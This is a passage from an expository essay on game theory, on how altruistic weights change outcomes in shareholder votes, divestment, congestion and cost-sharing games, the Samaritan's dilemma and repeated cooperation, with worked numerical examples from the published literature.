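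A small weight is enough because the majority's decision binds every shareholder. When voting on a cleanup, each shareholder considers its whole benefit but pays only a small part of its cost. Voters also count what the other shareholders lose, so they reject a cleanup that costs more than the harm it prevents. The majority therefore makes the efficient choice if most shareholders have any positive weight and their holdings are well diversified. This also holds if they vote on all their firms at once, since costs and benefits grow together, though people may resist if larger losses hurt them more per dollar.

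Divestment requires far more concern. In the model, it works by lowering the value of dirty firms until some managers decide to clean up. Clean and dirty firms then sell for the same price, but clean ones earn d less, and investors who hold only clean shares bear that loss. The formulas of Broccardo and colleagues imply that an investor who divests gives up at least three-quarters of d for each firm that becomes clean as a result. That amount is d when half of all investors divest, and more when fewer do.

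With DuPont's numbers, no investor divests unless at least one has a weight of 0.04 or more, about 70 million times the weight the small shareholder needs to vote for incineration. All firms become clean only if every investor has at least that weight. Divestment can lower the total by pushing firms into cleanups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

The same formulas apply to consumer boycotts. A small positive weight may not be enough to make someone boycott, because boycotters in this model have to switch all their purchases to the more expensive clean product. In the beef example, any positive weight leads to some restraint, because a beef eater can cut back slightly. The last kilogram is worth little more to them than its price, so they lose almost nothing by eating slightly less.

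The evidence that Broccardo and colleagues review mostly fits their view of divestment. One study found that divestment from apartheid South Africa did not affect the share prices of South African companies. The evidence on boycotts is mixed. One study found that US sales of French wine fell by 26 percent during a boycott over the Iraq war, but another disputed that the boycott had an effect.

Voting has its own weaknesses. If most shareholders are completely selfish, a vote achieves nothing, though divestment by the others might still have some effect. If voters count the pollution but not the cost to other shareholders, they approve too many cleanups. Someone also has to pay to put the proposal on the ballot. If that costs $1 million, an investor needs a weight of about 0.003 to join a fund that covers the cost through its fees. The model also treats people's weights as fixed, but a public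 campaign to divest may win over people who did not care before.

### When one vote rarely decides

Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholders vote as if their own vote decided the outcome, although it almost never does. This assumption is reasonable for choosing which way to vote, because a low chance of deciding the outcome reduces the expected private cost and the expected public gain by the same proportion. The low chance affects only whether voting is worth the trouble.

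Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argue that it can be worth the trouble even in a national election. Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and that the better candidate would bring each of 300 million people an average benefit of $100. The voter's own expected gain is a thousandth of a cent. Everyone's expected gain together is

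300 million × $100 ÷ 10 million = $3,000.

A voter with a weight of 0.01 values this at $30, which may well exceed the cost of voting. In a close election with ten times as many people, a voter would be roughly a tenth as likely to decide the result, but the result would affect ten times as many people. The expected benefit to others therefore does not shrink as the electorate grows.

Steelman objects in *The Paradox of Voting* that an hour of volunteering almost certainly does more good than an hour spent voting. That is true if the election is not close. If a vote has a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the election, its expected benefit to everyone combined is $30, which an hour of volunteering could easily match. Voters' mistakes also reduce the benefit. If they pick the better candidate only 55 percent of the time, the $3,000 falls to $300. The argument therefore supports voting in close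 elections by people with some ability to judge the candidates.

Similar reasoning applies to the beef buyer. Shops and farms do not adjust to every kilogram, but occasionally one purchase changes a decision about prices. Kaufmann and colleagues expect the average effect to remain, because each purchase has a small chance of causing a larger change instead of always causing a tiny one.

A takeover could also undo a shareholder vote for a cleanup. A selfish bidder can offer slightly more than the clean firm is worth, planning to make it dirty again, and threaten to pay less to anyone who holds out. Broccardo and colleagues argue that even concerned shareholders will sell, because one small holding almost never decides whether the bid succeeds. But with DuPont's numbers, a small shareholder gives up at most 19 cents by refusing. If there is even a 1 in a million chance that the refusal blocks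 the bid, its expected benefit to others is $331, and a weight of 0.0006 on that benefit is enough to justify refusing. Broccardo and colleagues' argument is stronger if everyone expects everyone else to sell, since the chance of blocking the bid is then close to zero. Legal defenses have also made it hard to take over a US company against the majority's wishes.

### Where a small weight is enough

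The same people can achieve very different results as shoppers and as voters. Suppose that a million identical beef buyers also own the farms, that all the harm from beef falls on outsiders, and that everyone gives the total, outsiders included, a weight of 0.01. As shoppers, they act as if beef cost 3 cents more per kilogram, which leaves about 99 percent of the loss.

Suppose they now vote on a tax of $5 per kilogram, with the revenue returned to them in equal shares. The tax costs each voter a little as a buyer and farm owner, but the outsiders gain twice as much as all the voters lose. A voter therefore supports it at any weight above about one in a million, and the tax removes almost all of the loss. Very small weights can be enough when an institution binds everyone and spreads the cost, provided that most voters have some concern for the people harmed. When most have none, individual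 restraint by the rest may be the only option, and it requires much more concern from each of them.

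## How concern for others can keep a bad outcome in place

When people have to act one at a time, concern for others can keep them in a bad arrangement that selfish people would leave, because whoever leaves first hurts those who stay. A vote can avoid this by moving everyone to a better outcome at once.

### Sharing an expensive facility

Suppose two people share a workshop that costs $4 a day and split the cost equally. Another workshop, just as good, costs $1 a day and stands empty. Someone who moves there alone pays $1 instead of $2, but the person left behind then has to pay the whole $4, $2 more than before. A selfish person would move. A person with a weight of 1/2 counts the other's $2 loss as $1, which cancels the $1 saved by moving. Both may therefore stay and together pay $4 a day, when they could share the other workshop for $1.

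Larger groups can get stuck with even more expensive facilities. If n people share a facility that costs K, each pays K/n. Someone who moves alone to a facility that costs 1 saves K/n − 1, and the others have to make up the K/n that this person used to pay. The person stays if the saving is at most r times that harm:

K/n − 1 ≤ r × K/n, or K ≤ n/(1 − r).

| Highest cost at which everyone may stay | r = 0 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 |
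|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 people | 10 | 13.3 | 20 | 40 |

Since the lowest possible total cost is 1, these costs are also the ratios of the worst equilibrium to the optimum. Chen and colleagues give this example and prove that no cost-sharing game with n agents has a higher ratio. In any equilibrium, 1 − r times what an agent pays is at most the full cost of the facilities it would use at the optimum, because otherwise it would switch to them. That full cost is at most n times the agent's share at the optimum. Adding up these bounds over all agents gives the limit of n/(1 − r).

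When people give full weight to the total cost, there is no limit to how inefficient an equilibrium can be. A person who moves alone to the new facility raises the total by 1, because the new facility adds its own cost while the others still pay the whole cost of the old one. The group saves the old facility's cost only when the last person leaves it.

The best outcome in this game is for everyone to use the cheap facility, and this is an equilibrium whatever weight players give to the total outcome, even zero. Concern for others is therefore not needed to sustain the best outcome, and it lets worse ones persist.

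With only two people, the trap may be easy to escape. Suppose the old workshop costs $3 and both people have a weight of 1/2. Both staying is an equilibrium, but either person does better to leave if they think there is more than a 1 in 12 chance that the other will leave. Someone who stays alone pays $3, compared with 50 cents if both move.

### Routes that drivers have to change together

Congestion can also hold people in place, even though a driver who leaves a road helps the others on it. Chen and colleagues show this with three drivers, each of whom has a bridge and a lane of their own. At a weight of 1/2, their example has these delays: a bridge takes 1.5 minutes for each driver using it, and a lane takes one minute for each driver using it. Every driver can choose between

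- a short route, over their own bridge and their own lane;
- a long route, over the other two drivers' bridges and the next driver's lane.

If everyone takes the short route, each trip takes 2.5 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, every bridge carries two drivers, and each trip takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes.

Suppose all three are on their long routes and one switches to the short route. That driver's bridge now carries three drivers and the lane carries two, so the trip takes 6.5 minutes, half a minute less than before. The switch adds four minutes to the others' trips on the bridge and lane the driver joins, and saves them three minutes on the bridges the driver leaves. The net harm to the others is one minute, so a driver with a weight of at least 1/2 has no reason to switch.

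Selfish drivers avoid this problem. The short route is faster for each of them whatever the other two do, so they all take it. If drivers don't randomize, the price of anarchy with these delays is 1 at any weight below 1/2 and 2.8 at any weight from 1/2 through full weight.

The change is less dramatic for linear congestion games as a class, because selfish drivers already do badly in some of them. Caragiannis and colleagues found that the worst ratio is (5 + 4r)/(2 + r), which rises from 2.5 to 3. (When drivers are infinitely many and small, a higher weight never makes traffic worse.)

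The ratio for the best equilibrium falls. Chen and colleagues' bound of 2/(1 + r) for linear congestion games is not exact. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, gives results that convert to an exact ratio of (√3 + 1)/(√3 + r). For cost-sharing games, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of

(1 − r)Hₙ + r, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

| Ratio to the optimum | r = 0 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 | r = 1 |
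|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion, worst equilibrium | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Linear congestion, best equilibrium | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Cost sharing by ten agents, worst equilibrium | 10 | 13.3 | 20 | 40 | No limit |
| Cost sharing by ten agents, best equilibrium (upper bound) | 2.93 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1.00 |

Bilò points out that in linear congestion games, the ratio for the best equilibrium always falls slightly more than the ratio for the worst one rises. In cost-sharing games, the worst ratio rises much faster than the bound on the best ratio falls. Whether concern for others helps in these games therefore depends heavily on which equilibrium a group reaches.

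### Why good and bad outcomes both become harder to leave

At the social optimum, every move that benefits the mover harms the others, so giving more weight to the total outcome can only help keep a group there.

Concern for others gives an agent a reason to stay at a bad outcome if moving alone would harm them. If moving alone would help them, concern gives the agent another reason to move, and the bad outcome may stop being an equilibrium.

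An agent that stays only out of concern for others is judging the effect of its own move correctly. With r below 1, it stays only if moving would harm others more than it would benefit the agent, so moving alone would lower the total. The total would rise only if several agents moved together. Giving full weight to the total outcome does not solve this problem, because it only ensures that no single move can raise the total. Chen and colleagues compare such an equilibrium to a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve although a better one exists further away.

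Concern for others can do more harm when it is unequal. Bilò shows that the worst ratio for linear congestion games rises to 17/3 (about 5.7) if agents may give each of the others a different weight, as long as nobody cares more about another agent than about themselves. In *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, Rahn and Schäfer (2013) construct games that approach this ratio. In these games, agents give full weight to the people they would delay by switching to a better choice and no weight to the people they would relieve, which discourages them from switching.

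### Games whose worst case stays the same

For valid utility games, the worst ratio is 2 at every weight. In these games, agents choose resources, such as sites for shops, under four conditions:

- The total depends only on which sites are in use, and using more sites never lowers it.
- The more sites are already in use, the less an additional site adds, or at least it never adds more.
- Each agent's payoff is at least the amount by which the total would fall if that agent withdrew.
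- The agents' payoffs add up to no more than the total, which may also include gains to others, such as customers.

Chen and colleagues give a small example that reaches the ratio of 2, which can be described with two shops. The first shop can open in the north or the south and earns 1 either way. The second can open in the north or stay closed, and earns 1 only if it opens while the first is in the south. The total is the number of areas with a shop, which is 2 if the first shop opens in the south and the second in the north, but 1 if the first opens in the north and the second stays closed.

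The shops can get stuck at a total of 1. If the first shop moves south on its own, its payoff and the total stay the same, because the north no longer has a shop. If the second opens in the north on its own, it earns nothing and serves no new area. Only a joint change would raise the total, so neither shop has a reason to act, whatever weight it gives the total.

Rahn and Schäfer explain why concern for others does not change the worst case. Suppose each agent's payoff is exactly what it adds to the total. The rest of the total is then what the group would have without that agent, so the agent's choice can't affect it. With no externality to take into account, the agent makes the same choice whatever weight it gives the total.

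In a valid utility game, agents can also receive more than they add to the total. Rahn and Schäfer show that replacing each agent's payoff with its contribution produces another valid utility game, and that the new game's bound of 2 also holds for the original game at any weight. Although the bound for the whole class is constant, concern for others may still have an effect in a particular game.

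### Coordination problems that selfish people don't have

Kenneth Corts argued in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish people have none. Two symmetric games with illustrative payoffs show how.

In the first, two students take an exam that their teacher grades on a curve. The payoffs include grades, learning and free time.

| | Other studies | Other does not study |
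|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| **Do not study** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 |

Selfish students both study, since studying is better for each whatever the other does, and they reach the highest total, 10. But if neither is studying, one who starts gains 2, while the other gets a lower grade and loses 4. If the weight is 1/2 or more, neither studying is therefore also an equilibrium, with a total of 8. Each student avoids studying to protect the other, and both are worse off than if they had been selfish.

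In the second game, two hikers have bites from different species of snake. Each carries an antivenom that works better on the other's bite, and can hand it over or keep it.

| | Other hands over | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand over** | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| **Keep** | 9, 1 | 6, 6 |

Two selfish hikers each keep their antivenom, for a total of 12, although they could reach 16 by exchanging. If one keeps their antivenom while the other hands theirs over, the first gains 1 compared with exchanging and the second loses 7, so the exchange becomes an equilibrium once the weight reaches 1/7. But both keeping their antivenom remains an equilibrium even at full weight, because a hiker who alone hands theirs over loses 5 and the other gains only 3.

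The risk is that one hiker hands over and the other keeps, which makes the total 10, less than if both had been selfish. At r = 1/2, handing over is best only if a hiker thinks the other is at least 58 percent likely to do the same. At full weight, that threshold falls to 25 percent.

If each hiker hands over with probability p, independently of the other, the average total is 12 − 4p + 8p². This is less than the 12 that selfish hikers get whenever p is between 0 and 1/2, but never by more than half a point, while a successful exchange adds four points. Concern is probably worth the risk in this game. It offers no such benefit in the exam game, because selfish students already reach the optimum.

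### Following one game instead of the worst of a class

Milchtaich argues that worst-case ratios can mislead about what happens when a group becomes more considerate, because the game with the worst ratio in its class may differ from one weight to another. In Chen and colleagues' example with the bridges, the delay on a bridge is 1 + r minutes per driver, so the roads change with the weight. A rising ratio for the class therefore does not show that any particular group would do worse. Testing that requires keeping the game fixed and changing only the weight.

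Some fixed games do get worse, as the bridge example does when the bridges' delay stays at 1.5 minutes per driver. Milchtaich gives a milder example in which both players have the same choices. Two people each have a job that needs either machine A alone or any two of machines B, C and D. If t people use a machine, the cost to each of them is t + 9 on A, t + 2.5 on B, and 2t + 1 on C or D.

The total cost is lowest, at 15, when one person uses B and C and the other uses B and D. This is an equilibrium at every weight, and the only kind of equilibrium at weights below 0.75. At weights of 0.75 and above, there is also an equilibrium in which one person uses A and the other uses C and D, for a total cost of 16. The person using A could lower their own cost by 1.5 by switching to B and C, but this would raise the other person's cost by 2.

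Milchtaich also proves that higher weights cannot lower the total at one particular equilibrium of each congestion game. If P is the game's potential function, which rises with every move that a selfish agent prefers, then the potential for agents with weight r is

(1 − r) × P + r × total.

The outcome with the highest potential is always an equilibrium. Raising the weight on the total cannot shift the highest potential to an outcome with a lower total. At the old weight, the original outcome had at least as high a potential as any other. A higher weight puts more emphasis on the total, which favors the original outcome over any outcome with a lower total, so the original still has the higher potential of the two.

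Agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because the potential may have several peaks, and no single agent's move can raise it from a lower peak. Milchtaich therefore looks for games in which every equilibrium has the highest potential. This is guaranteed if agents can always get from one pattern of use to another by switching one at a time, without the number of users of any facility ever moving away from its final level. If each extra user of a facility also adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before, a higher weight never makes the total outcome worse at any equilibrium, and full weight always leads to the optimum. With nonnegative costs, the price of anarchy is then at most 1/r, as it is for small drivers.

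The condition holds when all drivers make the same trip and each route includes at least one road that is on no other route. It also holds for the network in Braess's paradox and for chains of such networks.

Small changes to the network can break it. In another of Milchtaich's examples, two drivers make a two-stage trip. Each stage has a fast road, which takes 1 minute if one driver uses it and 4 minutes each if both do, and a slow road, which takes each driver 3 minutes. A bypass around both stages takes each driver 5 minutes. If each driver uses one fast road and one slow road, in opposite orders, their trips take 8 minutes in total. The total would be 7 if one took the bypass and the other took both fast roads. But neither driver can improve their own time or the total by switching alone, so they may keep their routes whatever weight from 0 to 1 they give the total.

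The condition holds, for example, when each driver chooses one road from a set of parallel roads. For linear delays, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the worst ratio is 4/(3 + r), where r is the weight. It falls from 1.33 for selfish drivers to 1.14 at r = 1/2 and 1 at full weight. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves the full-weight result for more general delays.

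These results assume that drivers don't randomize. Suppose that m drivers each pick one of m identical roads at random, and each road takes one minute per driver using it. No driver has a reason to favor any road, so this is an equilibrium whatever weight drivers give to the total. Chen and colleagues report that the expected total is 2m − 1 minutes, compared with m if every driver had a road to themselves. For a hundred drivers, that is 199 minutes instead of 100. Concern for others cannot help here, because the drivers don't know which roads the others will take.

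### Announcing the good outcome

A public announcement could help people coordinate. In the snakebite game, a hiker with a weight of 1/2 would have to believe, after hearing it, that the other is at least 58 percent likely to hand over their antivenom. If both hikers believe this, neither has a reason to back out of the exchange.

In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci give announcements a larger role. A coordinator publishes a plan that assigns each driver a route in the social optimum. Drivers still care about their actual travel time, but they calculate the delay they cause others as if everyone else were following the plan, whether or not they are. When the result is converted to the weight r, the worst ratio for linear delays is (5 − 2r)/(2 + r).

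| Worst ratio to the optimum | r = 0 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| With the optimum as the plan | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

The example of the three drivers and the bridges shows why this works. Suppose all three are on their long routes, and the plan assigns each the short one. A driver who switches to the short route saves half a minute and stops using two bridges and a lane that the plan reserves for others. By the ordinary measure, switching adds one minute of harm, but by the new measure it removes four, so the driver switches.

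This improvement comes from a change in what drivers care about as well as from better information. Drivers have to respect other people's planned routes even when those people are somewhere else. Drivers may be easier to persuade if they expect most others to follow the plan.

The coordinator also has to find a good plan, and computing the optimum of a large congestion game is hard. Bilò and Vinci show that an approximate plan weakens the guarantee in proportion. If the plan's total travel time is 10 percent above the optimum, the worst ratio at r = 1/2 is 1.76 instead of 1.60, still well below the 2.80 without a plan.

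Personal charges can produce the same behavior in selfish drivers. The coordinator charges each driver r times the delay they would cause to others who follow the plan. With the full charge (r = 1), every equilibrium in which drivers don't randomize is optimal, provided the total doesn't count the payments as a loss. For tolls that charge every user of a road the same amount, the best known guarantee is a total of at most twice the optimum. Personal charges do better, but the coordinator has to know which route the plan assigns to each driver.

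## How other people's responses can turn concern into a loss

Concern for others can lower the total outcome even in a game with only one equilibrium. A considerate act may change what other people want to do, and their response can reduce the total by more than the act itself raised it.

### The stereo and the party

Corts gives an example with two roommates, shown here with illustrative payoffs. One owns a stereo and can lend it or keep it. The other can have a quiet evening or throw a party, which would fail without the stereo. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. The owner's payoff is listed first.

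| | Quiet evening | Party |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the stereo** | 40, 40 | 16, 32 |
| **Lend it** | 38, 50 | 10, 62 |

A selfish owner keeps the stereo, and the roommate then prefers a quiet evening, for a total of 80.

Now suppose both put a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff. (Corts uses the equivalent weights of 1/4 on the other person's payoff and 3/4 on one's own.) On a quiet evening, lending lowers the owner's payoff by 2 and raises the roommate's by 10. If there is a party, it lowers the owner's by 6 and raises the roommate's by 30. A third of the roommate's gain exceeds the owner's loss in both cases, so the owner lends. With the stereo, the roommate gains 12 from a party and the owner loses 28. A third of 28 is about 9, which is less than 12, so the roommate holds the party and the total falls to 72. Lending and holding the party is the only equilibrium.

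The loss arises because the two decisions have different thresholds. The owner starts to lend at a weight of 1/5, but the roommate gives up the party only at 3/7. Between those weights the total is 72, and above 3/7 it is 88.

Full weight would prevent the loss, because the roommate would count the whole harm of 28 and stay quiet, while the owner would still lend. More generally, when r = 1, every social optimum of a game is an equilibrium, so if the game has only one equilibrium, it must be optimal.

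The order of the decisions also matters. If the owner decided first and foresaw the party, they would keep the stereo even at r = 1/3, and the total would stay at 80. If the roommate sent out the invitations first, the party would go ahead and the owner would lend the stereo.

The stereo does damage because it changes the roommate's incentives. Milchtaich proves that a higher weight never lowers the total in a two-player game if each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on that player's choice and one that depends only on the other player's choice. In such a game, neither player's choice affects what the other wants to do.

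### Stable and unstable equilibria

The roommates have different choices and different things at stake. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same choices and payoffs, Milchtaich shows that the effect of concern depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. Suppose that the players all make the same choice in equilibrium, and that this choice shifts gradually as r rises. The total rises if the equilibrium is stable throughout, and falls if incentives push players further away from it after any small departure.

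The argument for stable equilibria is short. Let x be the equilibrium choice at weight r, and y a nearby one at a higher weight s. Imagine the players switching from x to y one after the other. Let A be the average change in the payoff of whoever is switching, and B the average change in the total. Because x is stable at weight r, players on average lose by leaving it:

(1 − r)A + rB < 0.

Because y is stable at weight s, players would on average lose by switching back, so

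(1 − s)A + sB > 0.

Moving weight from A to B turns the average from negative to positive, so B must be positive, which means the total is higher at y than at x.

When players choose amounts, stability depends on the slope of the best response, which is how much more one player wants to produce when the other produces one more unit. Suppose two firms each produce one unit more than in equilibrium. If the slope is below 1, each wants to produce less than it does now, so they move back. If the slope is above 1, each wants to produce even more.

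The same slope determines what concern does. Suppose a higher weight makes each firm want to produce d less at any given output of its rival. If b is the slope and equilibrium output changes by x, then x = bx − d, so

x = −d/(1 − b).

With b below 1, output falls. With b above 1, it rises, although each firm has become more reluctant to produce.

Both cases occur in the Cournot market with two equilibria that Milchtaich uses as an example. Production costs nothing, and the price at a combined output of Q is

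1 ÷ [(Q + 0.4) × ln(Q + 1.4)]^1.5.

For selfish firms, the slope is about 0.91 at the equilibrium with lower output and 1.06 at the other. Since both are close to 1, a small change in r has a large effect.

| Per firm | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the stable equilibrium | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| Profit at the stable equilibrium | 0.159 | 0.268 |
| Output at the unstable equilibrium | 3.89 | 13.4 |
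| Profit at the unstable equilibrium | 0.050 | 0.015 |

Firms at the unstable equilibrium would earn more if they mildly resented each other. Much more concern would also help, because the unstable equilibrium disappears once r reaches 1/3. (The total here is the firms' combined profit and leaves out buyers.)

Milchtaich shows that in a symmetric market with two firms, concern never lowers profits below those of selfish firms if revenue is a concave function of combined output, meaning that each extra unit adds less revenue than the one before. The linear demand in the earlier market examples meets this condition.

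### How far the theorem reassures

If groups rarely stay at unstable equilibria, the theorem suggests that concern rarely causes a loss in symmetric games. How often it does depends on how behavior changes over time. In an animal population, a strategy that no mutant can invade is always stable in the sense the theorem requires. Milchtaich therefore expects closer relatives, who have a higher r, to do at least as well as more distant ones in the same game.

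The reassurance is weaker under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which an option's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Milchtaich gives an example that resembles rock-paper-scissors. The table shows the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | −2 |
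| **B** | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At each weight r below 1/2, the game has one equilibrium, in which players randomize. Selfish players choose A about 34 percent of the time, B 28 percent and C 38 percent, and receive 0.069 on average. The average payoff falls to 0.058 at r = 1/4 and 0.038 at r = 0.4, and it approaches zero as r approaches 1/2.

Option B is good for the group because its combined payoff with either A or C is 1. Concern makes B more attractive, but players randomize among all three options only if they find them equally good. They therefore have to choose A more often, because B does worst against A. At r = 1/4, they choose A 41 percent of the time and B only 26 percent.

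Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts with all three options in use always ends up at this equilibrium. The equilibrium is not stable in the stricter sense, because if some players switch from C to A, A becomes more attractive relative to C. A population can therefore settle at an equilibrium that the theorem does not cover, and greater concern can leave everyone there worse off.

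Asymmetric games are a larger gap. Milchtaich extends the theorem to these games by imagining that each player makes a plan for every role before learning which one they will have. (The printed theorem reverses the directions, but its proof has them right.) The extension does not help with two-player games with finitely many choices. In those games, an equilibrium is stable only if any player who deviates strictly loses. As the weight rises, such an equilibrium stays fixed and is eventually replaced by a different one, rather than shifting gradually. In the roommates game, the total drops from 80 to 72 at r = 1/5, even though the equilibrium is stable on both sides of that value.

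The theorem is therefore most useful for similar agents who adjust amounts, such as users of a commons. It provides little reassurance when people have different roles, such as givers and receivers of help.

### Help that discourages saving

Someone who expects help has less reason to avoid needing it. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma, after a 1975 paper by James Buchanan. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) analyze how two parties who care about each other can free ride on each other's concern. The parties may be two individuals, a welfare office and its client, or two units of an organization.

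Suppose a recipient has $100 to last two years. In the second year, a donor has $125 to spend and can give some of it to the recipient. Each person's satisfaction in a year is the square root of what they spend. The total is the recipient's satisfaction in both years plus the donor's in the second.

If both are selfish, the donor gives nothing and the recipient saves $50, for a total of 25.32. At r = 1/2, the donor gives until the recipient has a quarter as much to spend as the donor, which is a fifth of their combined money. Each dollar the recipient saves reduces the gift by 80 cents, so the recipient spends the whole $100 in the first year and receives $25 in the second. The total falls to 25.00.

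| Weight r | Saved | Gift | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $0 | 25.32 |
| 1/4 | $50 | $0 | 25.32 |
| 1/2 | $0 | $25 | 25.00 |
| 3/4 | $8 | $40 | 25.74 |
| 1 | $25 | $50 | 25.98 |

The recipient stops saving at a weight of about 0.45. The recipient also cares about the donor, but not enough to save in the first year so that the donor can keep more in the second. With higher weights, the recipient saves again and the donor gives more, so the total rises above its level under selfish behavior.

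At r = 1/2, both would be better off if the donor could promise $25 regardless of what the recipient saved. The recipient would then save $37.50, and the total would be 25.81. But once the recipient had saved that much, the donor would no longer want to give anything, so the recipient has no reason to believe the promise.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, point out that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage exploitation. In this example, if the donor visibly wasted $15 beforehand, leaving $110, the recipient would do better to save $50 than to rely on a gift. The donor would then end up with $110 instead of $100. The donor gains from the waste, but the total falls further, to 24.63.

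Compulsory saving, such as the social security that Lindbeck and Weibull discuss as a remedy, avoids this waste. A rule that made the recipient save $50 would bring the total back to 25.32, which is still below the optimum because the donor would still give nothing.

Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem appears to imply the opposite, as Dijkstra (2007) observes in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*. Under the theorem's conditions, even a selfish child maximizes the family's joint income because an altruistic parent will share it out afterwards. The two results differ in what the parent or donor can still divide. If the recipient's choice affected only the money available in the second year, the recipient would want that sum to be as large as possible, since they would receive a fifth of it. But the donor cannot divide money that was already spent in the first year.

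### Cooperation under threat of punishment

People who deal with each other repeatedly can deter exploitation by threatening to stop cooperating. Concern reduces the temptation to cheat, but Bernheim and Stark argue that it also makes agreements hard to enforce, because altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, adds that some punishments hurt altruists less. A fine, like a road toll, bothers them less if they count the money as a gain to whoever receives it.

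In a commons with two users, these effects nearly cancel. Suppose each user takes 1/4 of the resource in every period, which is optimal and gives each a payoff of 1/8. If either takes more, both permanently return to the one-shot equilibrium, where each takes 1/(3 + r) and gets (1 + r)/(3 + r)².

A user who cheats by taking x has a weighted payoff in that period of

x(3/4 − x) + (r/4)(3/4 − x).

The best choice is x = (3 − r)/8, which beats cooperating by (1 − r)²/64. In each later period, the cheater's weighted payoff is lower than under cooperation by

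(1 + r) × [1/8 − (1 + r)/(3 + r)²] = (1 + r)(1 − r)² ÷ [8(3 + r)²].

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, which is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of δ, a loss in every later period is worth δ/(1 − δ) times a loss today. Cheating therefore does not pay if δ is at least gain ÷ (gain + loss). The factor (1 − r)² cancels, leaving

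δ ≥ (3 + r)² ÷ [(3 + r)² + 8(1 + r)].

This threshold drops only slightly, from 0.529 for selfish users to 0.505 at r = 1/2, because the gain from cheating falls by 75 percent and the loss from punishment falls nearly as much, by 72 percent. Concern helps more when users are too impatient to cooperate fully. Even if concerned users play the one-shot equilibrium in every period, they waste much less than selfish users do.

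Concern can also make cooperation harder to sustain. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao 2008) studies two people who do each other favors. A favor of size a is worth a to the person who receives it and costs the giver c(a). The best size for the group is the one at which one more unit costs 1. After a betrayal, both permanently return to the favors they would do without any threat, where one more unit costs r. Selfish people then do no favors.

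| Discount factor needed for full cooperation | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Favors that cost a² | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| Favors that cost a⁴ | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.349 |

When a favor of size a costs a⁴, small favors cost almost nothing. Even after a betrayal, people with a weight of only 0.1 keep doing favors 46 percent as large as the best size, at less than 5 percent of the cost. They still get 60 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, so losing the other's cooperation is a much milder punishment for them than for selfish people, who would be left with nothing. Nakao shows that a small amount of concern makes cooperation harder whenever the marginal cost of favors rises slowly enough at first, which for costs of the form aᵏ means any k above 2.

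In this example, at a discount factor of 0.25, selfish people can just sustain full cooperation. People with a weight of 0.1 can sustain favors up to 89 percent as large, which leaves the total only about 2 percent below the maximum.

Nakao cites Ahlin and Townsend's study of group lending in Thailand as possible evidence. In that study, borrowers with strong social ties were more likely to default. Reluctance to punish could explain this, although close ties may affect repayment in other ways.

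### When concern softens anger

In the commons and the exchange of favors, punishing someone takes no added sacrifice, because both people return to what is best for them without a threat. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, study punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff. Their game takes place only once, so nobody punishes to improve later behavior. Members of a group first choose how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into a common project. They can then punish, out of anger, those who put in less than half of what they could.

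Concern for everyone's payoff offsets this anger, so members tolerate lower effort. Over some range of weights, each member does just enough to avoid punishment, and effort falls as concern rises.

Suppose a group has ten members, each unit of effort brings every member 0.2, and effort e costs e²/2. Suppose also that anger at someone who does nothing is equivalent to putting a weight of −0.2/9 on that person's payoff. Without any general concern for others, everyone puts in an effort of 0.5 to avoid punishment and receives 0.875. If members give each other's payoffs a general weight of 0.013, an effort of 0.2 is enough to avoid punishment, and everyone's payoff falls to 0.38. Such a small weight does this much harm because the anger it has to offset is also slight. If we extend the formulas to larger weights than Hwang and Bowles consider, effort returns to 0.5 at a weight of 1/6 and reaches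 the optimum of 1 at about 0.42, with no need for punishment.

The result depends on why people are angry. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that if people are angry on behalf of those a free rider has harmed, more concern could also mean more anger, which might cancel the effect. They cite an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues with American students that supports their assumption. Students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. This difference is small, but in the example a small drop in willingness to punish is enough to lower everyone's effort.

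## When only some agents weigh the total

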